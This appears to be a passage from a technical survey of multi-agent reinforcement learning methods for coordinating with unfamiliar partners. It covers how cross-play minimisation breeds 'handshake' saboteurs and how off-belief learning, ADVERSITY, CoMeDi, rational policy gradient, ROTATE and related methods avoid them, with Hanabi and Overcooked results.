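Because the objective subtracts the cross-play score, a policy's effective reward is R with a copy of itself and −R with any other policy. It is therefore a hostile partner to other policies. If it can distinguish copies from other partners, its best strategy is to cooperate with copies and sabotage the rest.

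Suppose two players each press a green or a grey button in each of ten rounds, and earn 1 point whenever both press green. The first policy in the population always presses green and scores 10 in self-play. A second policy that does the same scores 10 in self-play and 10 in cross-play with the first, so with λ = 0.5 its objective is 10 − 0.5 × 10 = 5.

Now suppose the second policy presses grey in the first round. If its partner also pressed grey, it presses green for the remaining nine rounds. Otherwise it keeps pressing grey. It scores 9 with a copy and 0 with the first policy, so its objective is 9. This beats honest play whenever λ is above 0.1, even though the game has only one sensible way to play.

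Sarkar and colleagues call an opening move of this kind a handshake. In their Overcooked example, one cook puts a plate down in an odd place. A copy of the same policy picks it up, while any other partner carries on fetching onions. If the plate is still there a moment later, the first cook sabotages the game. This barely lowers the self-play score, because copies rarely reach the situations that trigger sabotage. Handshakes are impossible in Blind Bandits, where neither player sees what the other does.

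The same work shows which part of the reasoning behind cross-play minimisation goes wrong. Suppose a developer has a set of conventions and scores it by pairing each test partner with the best match in the set. Adding a new convention π raises the average score by at least

p(π) · [J(π, π) − max J(π, π*)],

where p(π) is the probability that a test partner follows π, and the maximum is over the conventions π* already in the set. Training maximises the bracket and leaves out p(π), which nobody knows in advance. A saboteur makes the bracket large. But if the test partners are people who want to cook soup, almost none of them will behave like the saboteur, so p(π) is close to zero and the new policy adds nothing.

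Charakorn and colleagues acknowledge that LIPO gives agents an incentive to act against partners who behave differently, and that such agents may be unsuitable partners for people. They hope that an adaptive agent trained with these agents would instead learn to go along with whatever its partner is doing.

### Off-belief learning

Cui and colleagues' remedy builds on off-belief learning, which Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) developed in *Off-Belief Learning* to stop agents from inventing arbitrary conventions. In Hanabi, a hint that a card is green is grounded information because the rules guarantee that it is true. If the players have agreed to hint only at playable cards, the hint also means "play this", but the rules don't guarantee that the card is playable.

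Self-play creates such meanings by accident. An agent may take an action X slightly more often when its partner holds a playable card. The partner learns to play a card after seeing X, the reward reinforces the habit, and eventually X means "play", even if X itself reveals nothing about the card.

Off-belief learning breaks this loop by changing how the agent interprets the past. It starts from a fixed policy π₀, usually one that moves at random. Each round of training has four steps.

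1. The agent chooses an action based on what it has seen.
2. The algorithm deals a fictitious set of hidden cards that fits what the agent has seen, with the probabilities the cards would have if π₀ had made every earlier move.
3. It applies the agent's action to this fictitious game and lets the partner reply, using the policy in training.
4. It trains the agent on the fictitious rewards, and the real game continues with the agent's action.

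A random player would choose X just as often when the card was unplayable, so X gives no information about the card in the fictitious deals, and playing the card after X earns no extra reward. A colour hint is still useful because it is true no matter who gives it.

Hu and colleagues prove that each starting policy leads to a single result, provided the agent's choices keep a fixed amount of randomness, so separate training runs should agree. Developers can repeat the procedure, using each level's result as the starting policy for the next. A level-2 agent assumes that earlier moves came from a competent level-1 player, so if its partner passes up an apparently good move, it infers that the partner knows something. In Hanabi, level-1 agents scored 20.92 with themselves and 20.85 in cross-play. Level-4 agents scored 24.10 and 23.76, compared with 24.14 and 21.77 for Other-Play on the same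 network.

Level 1 also gives some protection against deceit, because the agent infers nothing from its partner's choice of moves. But the agent still plans as if its partner's future moves will be as good as its own, so a partner who deliberately plays bad cards can ruin the game. Hu and colleagues leave games with conflicting interests to future work.

### ADVERSITY

ADVERSITY, Cui and colleagues' method, starts with a trained policy μ, the "repulser", and trains a new policy π, the "adversary", to develop conventions that μ misinterprets. At each turn, the algorithm draws a partner for the fictitious game only after π has chosen an action.

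- With probability λ, the partner is the repulser. The algorithm deals hidden cards as if μ had made all the earlier moves, lets μ reply, and flips the sign of the rewards.
- With probability 1 − λ, the partner is a copy of π. The algorithm deals the cards as in ordinary off-belief learning, lets the copy reply, and leaves the rewards as they are.

If r and r′ are the rewards from the two players' moves, and V is the expected value of the rest of the game, the value of action a after history τ is, leaving out discounting,

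Q(τ, a) = (1 − λ) · E_π[r + r′ + V] + λ · E_μ[−r − r′ + V].

The subscripts show who the partner is. V assumes that the algorithm will redraw the partner at every later turn too.

A handshake no longer helps, because the partner's past behaviour says nothing about who comes next. Even after a series of moves that no copy of π would make, the next partner is a copy with probability 1 − λ. Cui and colleagues began training with λ = 0.25. At that setting, three kinds of move would have these immediate values:

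- A hint that gains 1 point with either partner is worth 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5.
- A hint that gains 1 point with a copy and loses 1 with the repulser, who misreads it, is worth 0.75 + 0.25 = 1.
- An unplayable card that loses 1 point with either partner is worth −0.75 + 0.25 = −0.5.

The policy therefore favors hints that its copies can interpret and the repulser can't, and it avoids throwing points away. This depends on sabotage losing about as many points with a copy as with the repulser. A move that lost 0.1 points with a copy and 1 point with the repulser would have a net value of −0.075 + 0.25 = 0.175, so training could still favor it.

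Training runs through seven levels, and λ falls by 0.08 per level until it reaches zero, so the last levels are ordinary off-belief learning. These levels can keep the new conventions because each level uses the beliefs of the level below to interpret past moves.

### The Hanabi experiment

Cui and colleagues compared ADVERSITY with a baseline they call self-play worst response, a simpler version of LIPO. The baseline policy plays three-quarters of its training games with itself and a quarter with the repulser, where rewards are inverted. Its partner stays the same for the whole game, so the policy has time to identify it.

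The experiments used four repulsers in two-player Hanabi. Rank Bot, trained with Other-Play, favours hints about rank. Color Bot received extra reward for colour hints. Clone Bot imitates recorded human games, and the fourth repulser is a level-5 off-belief agent. Each method was used to train three policies against each repulser, from different random seeds. In the table, "Between seeds" is the score when those three policies play together in pairs. The last column counts cards that a policy played with its repulser although the information already revealed proved them unplayable.

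| Repulser | Method | Self-play | With repulser | Between seeds | Knowingly unplayable cards per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank Bot | Baseline | 23.86 | 0.00 | 0.64 | 2.36 |
| Rank Bot | ADVERSITY | 24.22 | 1.94 | 24.09 | 0.06 |
| Color Bot | Baseline | 23.90 | 0.01 | 1.36 | 1.14 |
| Color Bot | ADVERSITY | 24.03 | 2.98 | 10.93 | 0.10 |
| Clone Bot | Baseline | 23.90 | 0.00 | 6.22 | 2.17 |
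| Clone Bot | ADVERSITY | 23.94 | 7.48 | 21.38 | 0.05 |
| Off-belief agent | Baseline | 23.82 | 0.00 | 3.39 | 2.04 |
| Off-belief agent | ADVERSITY | 24.11 | 9.07 | 8.33 | 0.09 |

Judged only by self-play and cross-play scores, the baseline looks better than ADVERSITY, because it plays almost as well with itself and is completely incompatible with every repulser. The last column shows how it becomes incompatible. An off-belief agent playing with itself makes about 0.06 such plays per game, through mistakes and risky bets, and ADVERSITY stays close to that rate. The baseline makes between 1.1 and 2.4, and three failed plays end the game with a score of zero. Its lowest count, against Color Bot, understates the problem, because a colour hint rarely proves that a card is unplayable, and the policies in that case played cards blindly instead.

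The lives lost support the same conclusion. The baseline policies caused 2.67 of the 3 lost lives per game. ADVERSITY policies caused 1.42, slightly under half, as we would expect if the two players misunderstood each other but neither was trying to lose.

The baseline policies also sabotaged games with partners they had never trained with, knowingly playing 1.57 unplayable cards per game with the other three repulsers. ADVERSITY policies did worse with some partners than with others, for reasons that make sense in Hanabi. Those trained against Rank Bot learned to mark playable cards with colour hints. They scored about 2 with Rank Bot but about 20 with Color Bot and with the off-belief agent. The baseline policies trained against Rank Bot scored about 1 or less with either of those two partners.

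Agreement between seeds shows whether a method finds a convention that follows from the game and the repulser, or an arbitrary one. The three ADVERSITY policies trained against Rank Bot were almost interchangeable, with a cross-play score of 24.09. Agreement was much weaker among those trained against Color Bot and the off-belief agent. The three policies trained against the off-belief agent also varied widely in their scores with it (1.67, 5.53 and 20.00, averaging 9.07), and the one that scored 20.00 had barely moved away from the convention it was supposed to avoid. ADVERSITY prevented sabotage in all four cases but did not reliably produce a different style of play. It also takes a lot of compute, which Cui and colleagues name as its main limitation.

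### Mixed play in fully observed games

ADVERSITY depends on hidden information. In Hanabi, many possible hands fit what a player has seen, so the algorithm can nearly always deal cards that make a stranger's moves look normal. Sarkar and colleagues explain that this is impossible in their version of Overcooked, where both cooks see the whole kitchen. If the plate is still in its odd place, the algorithm has no hidden information it can change to make the scene look like one that two copies of the same agent would have produced.

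Their method, CoMeDi, makes such scenes part of self-play. It trains one policy at a time and adds a third kind of game, mixed play, to self-play and cross-play. Up to a random moment in a mixed-play game, the algorithm picks each player's action at random from either the new policy or an older one. After that moment, copies of the new policy control both cooks, and only this second part counts for training. For a new policy π and the most compatible older policy π*, the method minimises

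−J(π, π) + α · J(π, π*) − β · J_M(π, π*),

where J_M is the reward from the second part of mixed play, and α and β are weights. A cook who sees the abandoned plate may now be with a stranger or at the start of a stretch of self-play. Sabotage would cost points in the second case, so a large enough β makes it unprofitable.

Sarkar and colleagues tested the weights in a game called Balance Beam. Two players stand on a line of five positions, and both must move one or two places in each of two turns. They score when they land on the same spot, and stepping off the line ends the game with a penalty. A perfect pair scores 2. Without mixed play, the second policy scored 1.62 with itself, and 16% of its games with the first policy ended with a player stepping off the line. With β = 0.5, it never stepped off, and it scored 2 with itself but only 0.2 with the first policy. With β = 1, the two policies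 became too compatible, and 24% of their games together were perfect. The developer therefore has to find a weight that removes the sabotage but keeps the policies different.

Twenty-five people also played Overcooked with agents trained on populations of eight policies. In a ring-shaped kitchen where cooks easily get in each other's way, they served an average of 3.68 dishes with the CoMeDi agent, 2.48 with an agent whose training population came from cross-play minimisation alone, and 2.08 with a self-play agent. A separate group of eight people averaged 3.25 with an expert human partner. The result is good evidence that CoMeDi helps with unfamiliar conventions, but the study did not test sabotage, since every participant was trying to serve soup.

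Mixed play works only if repeating a handshake lowers the players' reward. Sarkar and colleagues warn that if players can signal without losing reward, copies can identify themselves again at every step, so a policy can resume sabotage the moment the signal stops. They suggest removing such signals or penalizing their use. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) later found that CoMeDi agents still sabotage in one Overcooked kitchen, and proposed admitting only policies that are a best response to some partner.

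*Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (2025) keeps the idea behind mixed play but produces the games differently. It starts from situations that arise in cross-play and uses a learned model of the game to simulate how two copies of the same agent would continue, so it needs fewer real games than CoMeDi. *PopGen* (2026) instead uses a language model to write varied descriptions of how a partner might behave and turn them into working agents. Training with these partners improved the final agent's worst-case score, though it has not yet played with people.

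### Whether to train with saboteurs

In these methods, "adversarial" describes a training objective. The methods are meant to produce cooperative partners, and even ADVERSITY's "adversary" is supposed to be a skilled teammate with an unfamiliar style. Cui and colleagues call adapting to saboteurs "a non-goal" because such partners offer only "actively poor and adversarial game play" rather than a different way to play.

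In Hanabi, a partner can end the game with a score of zero by playing three bad cards, and the agent can do little to stop it. The agent learns almost nothing from such games, and its score in them is almost useless as a measure of its skill.

Sabotage also makes tests of conventions less reliable. *ROTATE* (2025) tests agents with a pool of partners, some of them trained with BRDiv, another method that minimises cross-play scores, and notes that these partners behave more adversarially than the rest. It takes the large gap between the scores of matched and unmatched pairs as evidence that the pool contains diverse conventions. But the Hanabi baseline produced an even wider gap mostly through sabotage, so the gap alone can't show whether a pool contains diverse conventions or saboteurs.

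There is still a case for training with some saboteurs, because a partner that cooperates with its own kind and sabotages strangers is a realistic threat. One firm's delivery robots might make way for each other and block a rival's. The Hanabi baseline behaves much like this, scoring about 24 with its copies and almost nothing with the repulsers. Sarkar and colleagues argue that such policies add nothing, but they assume that p(π) is close to zero. That is reasonable for volunteers in a cooking game, but less so where a partner's owner profits from the agent's failure.

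Whether the agent can learn anything useful depends on what it can do once its partner sabotages it. In the ten-round button game, suppose the agent can leave after any round and work alone for 0.5 points a round. If it presses green throughout, it earns nothing with a saboteur. If it leaves after the first failed round, it earns 9 × 0.5 = 4.5 points. But a well-meaning partner may have pressed the wrong button once, and by leaving, the agent gives up the 4.5 additional points it could have earned by staying. If the partner is a saboteur, the agent loses only 0.5 points by waiting one more round, and the partner's second press helps it tell which kind of partner it has. An agent trained only with cooperative partners has no reason to learn when to leave.

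The agent could also copy the handshake. If it pressed grey in the first round, the saboteur would mistake it for a copy of itself and the two would earn 9 points. This is an extreme form of the compliance that Charakorn and colleagues hope for, and there is some evidence that training with a population prone to sabotage does no harm. In a small, cramped kitchen, people served 4.28 dishes with Sarkar and colleagues' agent trained on cross-play minimisation alone, compared with 3.68 for self-play and 4.72 for CoMeDi. But those people had no handshake to copy. Each training run also seems to invent its own signals, since Hanabi baseline policies from different seeds averaged between 0.64 and 6.22 points together. An agent that had learned one group's handshake would therefore probably fail to give the correct handshake to another group.

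Developers could keep the saboteurs in a separate pool and report a score for each pool. In Hanabi, they can already separate saboteurs from other partners by counting the cards a partner plays despite knowing they are unplayable. But this measure relies on the rules of that game, and Cui and colleagues say they have no general test for sabotage.

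## Restricting adversaries to rational partners

Counting the cards a player knows to be unplayable detects sabotage only in Hanabi. Lauffer and colleagues propose a criterion that applies to any game. During training, an adversary may use a policy only if that policy is a best response to some possible partner. In Overcooked, walking anticlockwise round the kitchen meets this criterion because it is the best response to a partner who does the same. An action that does worse than some alternative with every partner does not meet it. The criterion is meant to make adversarial training, which has worked well in zero-sum games, useful in cooperative ones.

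### Why ordinary adversarial training collapses

Adversarial training trains a victim to maximise its reward and an adversary to minimise the victim's reward. In a zero-sum game, this exposes faults that the victim can fix. For example, if the victim plays rock too often in rock-paper-scissors, the adversary switches to paper, and the victim learns to play rock less.

Lauffer and colleagues use a small common-payoff game to show why this fails when the players share a reward. The victim chooses A or B, and the adversary chooses C, D or E. These payoffs match their results:

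| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The adversary plays E every time. If the victim plays A with probability p, its expected reward is −p − (1 − p) = −1 for every value of p. Reinforcement learning improves a policy by comparing better outcomes with worse ones, so it can't improve the victim's policy when all outcomes are equally bad. In larger games, the adversary refuses to help. Lauffer and colleagues call this self-sabotage because the adversary acts against the reward the game gives it.

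### The rationality constraint

Their remedy, rationality-preserving policy optimisation, keeps the adversary's objective but limits its choice of policies. If Oᵢ is player i's objective in training, the player solves

max Oᵢ(π₁, …, π_m), subject to πᵢ being a best response to some π′,

where π′ is a policy for the other players. It can be any policy they could play, whether or not they ever play it.

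In the small game, C is the best response to A, D is the best response to B, and any mixture of C and D is a best response to a partner who plays A and B equally often. E is never a best response, so the adversary is left with C, which gives the victim p, and D, which gives it 1 − p. The adversary picks whichever gives the victim less, so the victim does best at p = 1/2, where it gets 0.5 against either. The attacks it meets before reaching that point also show how it can improve. For example, a victim that always plays A meets D, and can improve by playing B more often.

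The constraint also catches subtler sabotage. Suppose a developer wants two different pairs of policies for this common-payoff game:

| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| B | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The sensible answer is (A, C) and (B, E), where each pair scores 1 and mixing the pairs scores 0. Replacing C with D lowers the first pair's score by only 0.1, but it lowers the score for a mismatch with B from 0 to −1. An objective that subtracts cross-play scores will therefore favor D whenever it gives them a weight above 0.1. The rationality constraint excludes D because it is worse than C against both A and B. Lauffer and colleagues argue that ADVERSITY and CoMeDi can't exclude it, because both work by making it hard for a policy to distinguish unfamiliar partners from copies of itself, and a one-move game already provides no way to distinguish them.

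The same test excludes honest partners who are second-best. It rules out D, even though D earns 0.9 with A. Likewise, a person who cooks well but slowly is not a best response to anyone who needs the soup quickly. An agent trained only against rational adversaries may therefore never practise with the incompetent partners it will meet.

### Rational Policy Gradient

A learning algorithm can't easily check whether a suitable partner exists for every policy it considers. Rational Policy Gradient (RPG) avoids this check by giving each adversary a training partner called a manipulator. The adversary, one of the "base agents", learns only to maximise its ordinary reward with the manipulator, in a separate copy of the game. The manipulator's role is to play so that the adversary learns behaviour that makes the victim fail. Developers discard the manipulators after training.

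The manipulator never interacts directly with the victim, so it can affect the victim's reward only through the adversary's learning. RPG therefore borrows from opponent shaping, a family of methods in which one agent chooses its behaviour to influence what another agent learns. Each update has four steps.

1. A copy of the adversary plays with the manipulator and takes one or more learning steps towards a higher reward.
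2. The updated copy plays with the victim, which gives a value for the adversarial objective.
3. The algorithm calculates how a small change in the manipulator's policy would have altered the copy's learning, and so the objective. It changes the manipulator in the direction that helps the objective.
4. The real adversary takes an ordinary learning step with the manipulator.

The first small game shows why the look-ahead matters. Leave out E, and let the manipulator play B with probability m and the adversary play D with probability q. Their reward together is (1 − m)(1 − q) + mq, which changes with q at the rate 2m − 1. After a learning step of size α, the adversary therefore plays D with probability

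q′ = q + α(2m − 1).

The victim, which plays A with probability p, then earns p(1 − q′) + (1 − p)q′. This reward changes with m at the rate 2α(1 − 2p). If the victim plays A more than half the time, the rate is negative, so the manipulator hurts the victim by playing B more often, which teaches the adversary to play D. Without the look-ahead, m would not appear in the victim's reward, and the manipulator would have nothing to learn from. Lauffer and colleagues found that looking several steps ahead also made training settle on the equal mixture of A and B.

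Adversaries that train only with manipulators may behave erratically with anyone else, and a manipulator could exploit this by keeping its adversary's training as unlike the real game as possible. RPG therefore adds "partner-play", which puts a small weight on games with the agents the adversary will face in evaluation. Weights of 0.05 to 0.1 worked best for finding different policies, and weights of 0.1 to 0.2 worked best for making policies robust. If the weight is too large, the manipulator loses its influence.

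RPG's agents have not been proven to converge to rational policies. Its look-ahead gradient estimates are noisy and need large batches of games. It is also slow. Lauffer and colleagues report that adversarial diversity roughly doubles training time by doubling the number of agents, and that adding manipulators slows it by about another factor of three.

### Policies that differ without sabotage

Applied to adversarial diversity, RPG gave these scores in Overcooked's cramped room, a small kitchen with everything close at hand:

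| Method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial diversity | 240 | 1.25 |
| CoMeDi | 220 | 2 |
| Adversarial diversity with RPG | 240 | 240 |

By the usual measure, the first two methods found incompatible conventions and RPG found none. But recordings of the games show that agents from the first two methods blocked the plate dispenser so that their partners couldn't finish a dish. Lauffer and colleagues conclude that this kitchen offers very little real diversity, and that only sabotage can produce a low cross-play score there. Partner-play may also have helped RPG score 240 by giving the policies some direct practice with one another.

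RPG did find different policies where the game rewards them. In STORM, two players pick up green and red coins on a grid. When they interact, the game draws one coin from each player's collection, and both get 1 point if the colours match. One RPG policy learned to collect green coins and another learned to collect red. When the two were paired, each began with its own colour, then adapted to the mismatch by picking up a coin of its partner's colour, which earned a partial reward. CoMeDi drove cross-play scores in the same game to zero. Lauffer and colleagues then added a square that takes 0.1 points from both players for every step either stands on it. CoMeDi policies learned to use the square against unfamiliar partners, while RPG policies avoided it.

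The resulting agents also coped better with unfamiliar partners. In forced coordination, a kitchen where one cook has to pass onions to the other, two groups of self-play agents trained with different amounts of randomness could not work together at all. RPG agents scored almost perfectly with every partner tested. In two more complicated kitchens, RPG agents worked together much better than self-play agents did, but not perfectly.

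### Attacks on trained agents

RPG can also search for faults in a trained agent. In the cramped room, a self-play agent scored 240 with itself but 4.6 with a rational adversary. The self-play agent's policy relied on both cooks circling clockwise, but the adversary circled anticlockwise, so each waited for the other to move aside. The self-play agent failed to handle an unfamiliar convention, since the adversary's policy would have suited a partner who also circled anticlockwise.

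Lauffer and colleagues ran a larger comparison in a version of STORM where players can't see each other's position. They tested each victim against an unconstrained attack that used a method designed for zero-sum games, a rational attack that minimised the victim's reward, and a rational attack that maximised the victim's regret. Regret here means the gap between what another agent can earn with the adversary and what the victim earns with it. PAIRED, one of the training methods, also uses regret.

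| How the victim trained | Score in training | Unconstrained attack | Rational attack on reward | Rational attack on regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.98 | 0.0 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Adversarial training | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial training with RPG | 0.65 | 0.0 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| PAIRED | 0.13 | 0.0 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| PAIRED with RPG | 0.93 | 0.0 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Adversarial diversity | 0.00 | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
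| Adversarial diversity with RPG | 0.98 | 0.0 | 0.96 | 0.25 |

Adversarial training and PAIRED did far better with RPG than without it, and held up under both rational attacks. The self-play agent looks equally robust under the attack on reward, but the stronger attack, on regret, found a fault that the first had missed and cut the agent's score to 0.16. A good score in either column therefore shows only that one search failed to find a weakness, and a better search might still find one.

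### What the zeros mean

Every victim scores 0.0 against the unconstrained attacker, which learned to collect no coins. A point in STORM requires a coin from each player, so no policy can score with a partner who has none, and we can't learn anything about the victims from these scores. Zero is the game's maximin value, and all seven victims achieve it.

To compare agents' resistance to a hostile partner, researchers need a game in which an agent can score alone. Overcooked has such a kitchen, called asymmetric advantages, where each cook has a separate half with everything needed to make soup. *ROTATE* includes a relevant baseline, Minimax Return, which trains an agent with partners that minimise its score and need not be competent. The ROTATE method itself, described below, requires competent partners. These are their average scores with new teammates:

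| Task | Minimax Return | ROTATE |
|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 258.6 | 251.7 |
| Forced coordination | 36.3 | 107.0 |
| Level-Based Foraging (% of apples collected) | 19.0 | 89.5 |

Training with unrestricted adversaries worked very badly when agents depended on each other, as Lauffer and colleagues would predict, but it gave the best result of all the methods tested when an agent could manage alone. A victim can still learn when its partner refuses to help, as long as it has something useful to do by itself.

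The test teammates were competent and assumed to be acting in good faith, so even this comparison doesn't show how the agents would fare with a hostile partner. An unconstrained attack in the asymmetric kitchen would be more informative, especially if researchers compared each agent's score with the highest score it could have guaranteed itself.

### Regret as a training signal

Other methods from 2025 avoid sabotage without requiring a best response. Several replace the adversary's goal of making the agent score badly with the goal of making it score worse than it could have. *ROTATE* defines the cooperative regret of an agent with teammate π as

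J(π, best response to π) − J(π, agent).

In the game with A, B and E, a teammate that always plays E produces no regret, because even its best possible partner gets −1. When an agent always plays A, a teammate playing D produces a regret of 1 − 0 = 1, so regret alone is enough to make the adversary choose D over E.

Restricting adversaries to rational partners isn't always enough. *ROTATE* gives an example in which a teammate playing X earns the team 5 points whatever the agent does, while a teammate playing Y earns 1 point if the agent plays A and 0 if it plays B. If the agent plays A with probability p, its regret is 0 with X and 1 − p with Y. The teammate that maximises regret therefore plays Y, even though Y gives every agent a lower score.

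The first part of the remedy is a bonus for competence. The teammate maximises regret plus λ times its score with its best partner. In the example, X is now worth 5λ and Y is worth 1 − p + λ, so X always wins if λ is above 0.25. More generally, a teammate that maximises this objective must achieve a score with its best partner of at least

(λ · R_max + R_min)/(λ + 1),

where R_max is the highest score any teammate can achieve with its best partner, and R_min is the lowest score any teammate can inflict on the agent. With λ = 3, the guarantee lies three-quarters of the way from R_min to R_max.

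This doesn't stop handshakes. In the ten-round button game from the previous section, an honest teammate scores 10 with an agent that always presses green, so the teammate produces no regret and is worth 10λ. A handshaking teammate scores 9 with a partner who knows the signal and 0 with the agent that always presses green, so it produces a regret of 9 and is worth 9 + 9λ. The handshaking teammate is worth more whenever λ is below 9.

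ROTATE therefore applies both regret and competence to situations that come up during play, as well as to the start of the game. These situations come from the teammate's games with its best partner and with the agent. If a teammate keeps pressing grey forever after a failed handshake, even its best partner can gain nothing, so the teammate loses the competence bonus for those situations. In a five-round test game with an explicit sabotage button, teammates trained on regret measured only from the start of the game were almost certain to press the button in over a third of possible situations, while ROTATE teammates almost never pressed it. ROTATE also beat the other methods with new teammates in five of six tasks, all except asymmetric advantages.

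Training with the most cooperative teammates did not always best prepare the agent for new ones. In one Overcooked kitchen, raising the competence bonus steadily improved the agent's training scores, but its scores with new teammates were highest at intermediate values of the bonus.

### Two gaps in the definition of rationality

*ROTATE* points out that a teammate can be a best response to one partner while sabotaging situations that this partner never reaches. The handshake in the button game, for example, is a best response to its own copy because no other policy scores more than 9 with that copy. The handshake never has to carry out its threat to press grey for ever when it plays with its copy, so the threat doesn't lower their score. The policy therefore passes Lauffer and colleagues' test, even though a stranger paired with it scores 0.

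Ties between policies leave another gap in the definition. In STORM, every policy earns 0 with a partner that never collects a coin, so every policy is a best response to that partner. The unconstrained attacker never collected a coin either, so the definition, taken literally, allows its behavior. One way to exclude it would be to require a best response to a partner that uses every available move at least occasionally, because collecting coins would then sometimes earn a reward.

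RPG's good results in STORM must therefore depend on how it trains its agents as well as on the definition. A manipulator that collects no coins leaves its adversary indifferent between all policies, so the adversary has no reason to learn sabotage. Partner-play then makes the adversary favour helping.

### Adversaries built from cooperative partners

*Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (Chaudhary, Liang et al., 2025) introduces GOAT, a method that restricts the adversary by controlling what it can imitate. GOAT first trains a generative model on 100,000 games between cooperative agents. The model learns to turn a list of numbers into a partner's behaviour, so that different lists give different styles of play. GOAT then freezes the model, so the adversary can choose only the list. The adversary looks for partners with whom the agent's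 score falls furthest below the score the partner gets when playing with a copy of itself.

The frozen model rules out most deliberate sabotage because its training data contain none, but it can still produce a useless partner. When Chaudhary and colleagues had the adversary minimise the agent's score instead of maximising regret, it found a partner that stood still in a corner. When it maximised regret, it kept moving to new partner styles as the agent improved. In a study with 40 people, GOAT agents scored 38% more than agents trained with the previous best method in a kitchen where players could cook with tomatoes or onions, but there was no significant difference in a simpler kitchen.

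*Unsupervised Partner Design Enables Robust Ad-hoc Teamwork* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues, 2025) needs no recorded partners because it builds each partner from the agent's own policy. At each step the partner follows that policy with probability 1 − ε and otherwise acts at random, sometimes with a lasting preference for certain actions, such as moving left. The algorithm generates many such partners, runs ten games with each, and keeps those whose scores vary most.

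The algorithm excludes saboteurs without having to define them, because it chooses partners by how much the agent's score with them varies. If the agent scores 0 in half its games with a partner and 20 in the other half, the variance is 100. If it always scores 0, the variance is 0, and the algorithm drops the partner because the agent can't learn from it. The method averaged 94.4 points with new Overcooked partners, compared with 76.8 for the best earlier method. Most of this gain came from how it generates partners, since choosing among them at random still gave 90.0. The partners differ mainly in skill and simple habits, and Ruhdorfer and colleagues leave differences in preferences, intentions and goals to future work.

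*A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis, 2025) gives the adversary still less freedom. The adversary can only choose how often the agent meets each partner in an existing set, so however hostile it is, it can't make the agent face a saboteur unless the set already contains one.

### Putting a price on deviation

Newer work has also tried adversaries that may do almost anything, at a cost. Qu, Lanzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, train each agent against an imaginary adversary that takes over its partner's policy. The agent values its own policy x, with a partner who plays y, at

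min over p of [ U(x, p) + (1/τ) · KL(p, y) ],

where U is the agent's expected reward and KL measures how far the adversary's policy p departs from y. A small τ makes departures expensive, so the agent more or less trusts its partner. As τ grows, the agent approaches the policy that secures its maximin value.

The games in this work depart slightly from a common payoff, because each player's own effort is subtracted from the shared reward it receives. In one example, both players get 1 if at least one of them works, and a player who works loses 0.4. If the partner works 95% of the time, an agent expects 0.95 from being idle and 0.6 from working, so it free-rides. When τ is 10, the adversary can make the partner idle every time for a penalty of (1/10) · ln(1/0.05) ≈ 0.30. Being idle is then worth only about 0.30 to the agent, while working is worth 0.6 whatever the partner does, so the cautious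 agent works.

Qu and colleagues found the same effect in a version of Overcooked that penalizes players for moving and colliding. In all 30 runs of a standard method, one cook left most of the work to the other. With the new method, both cooks worked, and they did better with partners from other runs. The researchers also had pairs of small language models debate maths problems. The new method raised the share of problems that both models got right by 1.7 to 13.8 percentage points, depending on the pair.

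This adversary still starts from a cooperative partner. If the partner never takes an action, the penalty for making it do so is infinite, however harmful the action would be. *Learning to Contest* (2026) instead trains cooperators with free-riders that have their own reward and keep learning. It measures how much a new free-rider can gain at the cooperators' expense, on a scale where 1 appears to mean no advantage. The new free-rider scored about 1.2 to 1.5 against cooperators trained with free-riders that kept learning, and 1.8 to 2.2 against those trained with fixed ones.

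*Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies* (2026) does not require adversaries to be rational. It penalises a policy for being exploitable by a fixed pool of hostile strategies, such as one that always defects, and rewards it for working well with a separate pool of cooperative partners. Putting the same strategy in both pools cancels the benefit, because training then rewards and penalises the same action.

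### Partners with a different reward

Lauffer and colleagues judge rationality by the rewards written into the game, so a rational adversary in a common-payoff game would want some partner to succeed. A real partner may have other interests, and the guarantee doesn't cover such a partner. In the game with A, B and E, the trained victim gets at least 0.5 from any partner that is rational by the shared reward. But a partner that is rewarded for minimizing the victim's reward plays E, and the victim gets −1.

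Suppose a developer can keep this agent out of the game and get 0. If the agent enters, it gains 0.5 with a rational partner and loses 1 with a hostile one. By the same rule as in the lever game, entering is worthwhile only if fewer than one-third of partners are hostile. The developer can't settle this choice through training, because it depends on the share of partners who are hostile.

The formal definition allows each player its own reward function, so a developer who knows the partner's interests can include them. Even then, a rational adversary may still do harm. Lauffer and colleagues show this with chicken, a mixed-motive game in which each player can yield or press on. If both press on, each loses 10. If only one does, that player gains 1 and the other loses 1. The adversary presses on every time, with or without the rationality constraint, and the victim learns to yield and lose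 1. The constraint allows this because pressing on is the best response to a victim that yields.

In a zero-sum game the constraint has no effect, because the policy that hurts the victim most is also the adversary's best response to that victim. If the partner's reward in the first small game is −1 times the victim's, E becomes the best response to both A and B. The constraint then permits only E, so the victim again gets a reward of −1 and cannot improve it.

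## Adversarial policies against agents trained by self-play

An adversarial policy uses only ordinary moves in the game and is trained to make one fixed agent, the victim, fail. Such policies have beaten agents trained by self-play in zero-sum games, where self-play ought to work best because the agent practises against an opponent that is always rewarded for beating it. The victims do well against strong normal opponents, and they include a Go program that plays better than any human.

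### The attacker's problem

In *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019), the attacker controls one player in a two-player game. It can play against the victim as often as it likes, but it can't see inside the victim's network or alter the victim's inputs. The victim's policy stays fixed.

Because the victim is fixed, the attack becomes an ordinary learning problem. In the full game, the next state s′ depends on the current state s, the attacker's action a and the victim's action b. If the victim picks b with fixed probabilities π(b | s), the attacker faces the transition probabilities

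T′(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π(b | s) · T(s′ | s, a, b).

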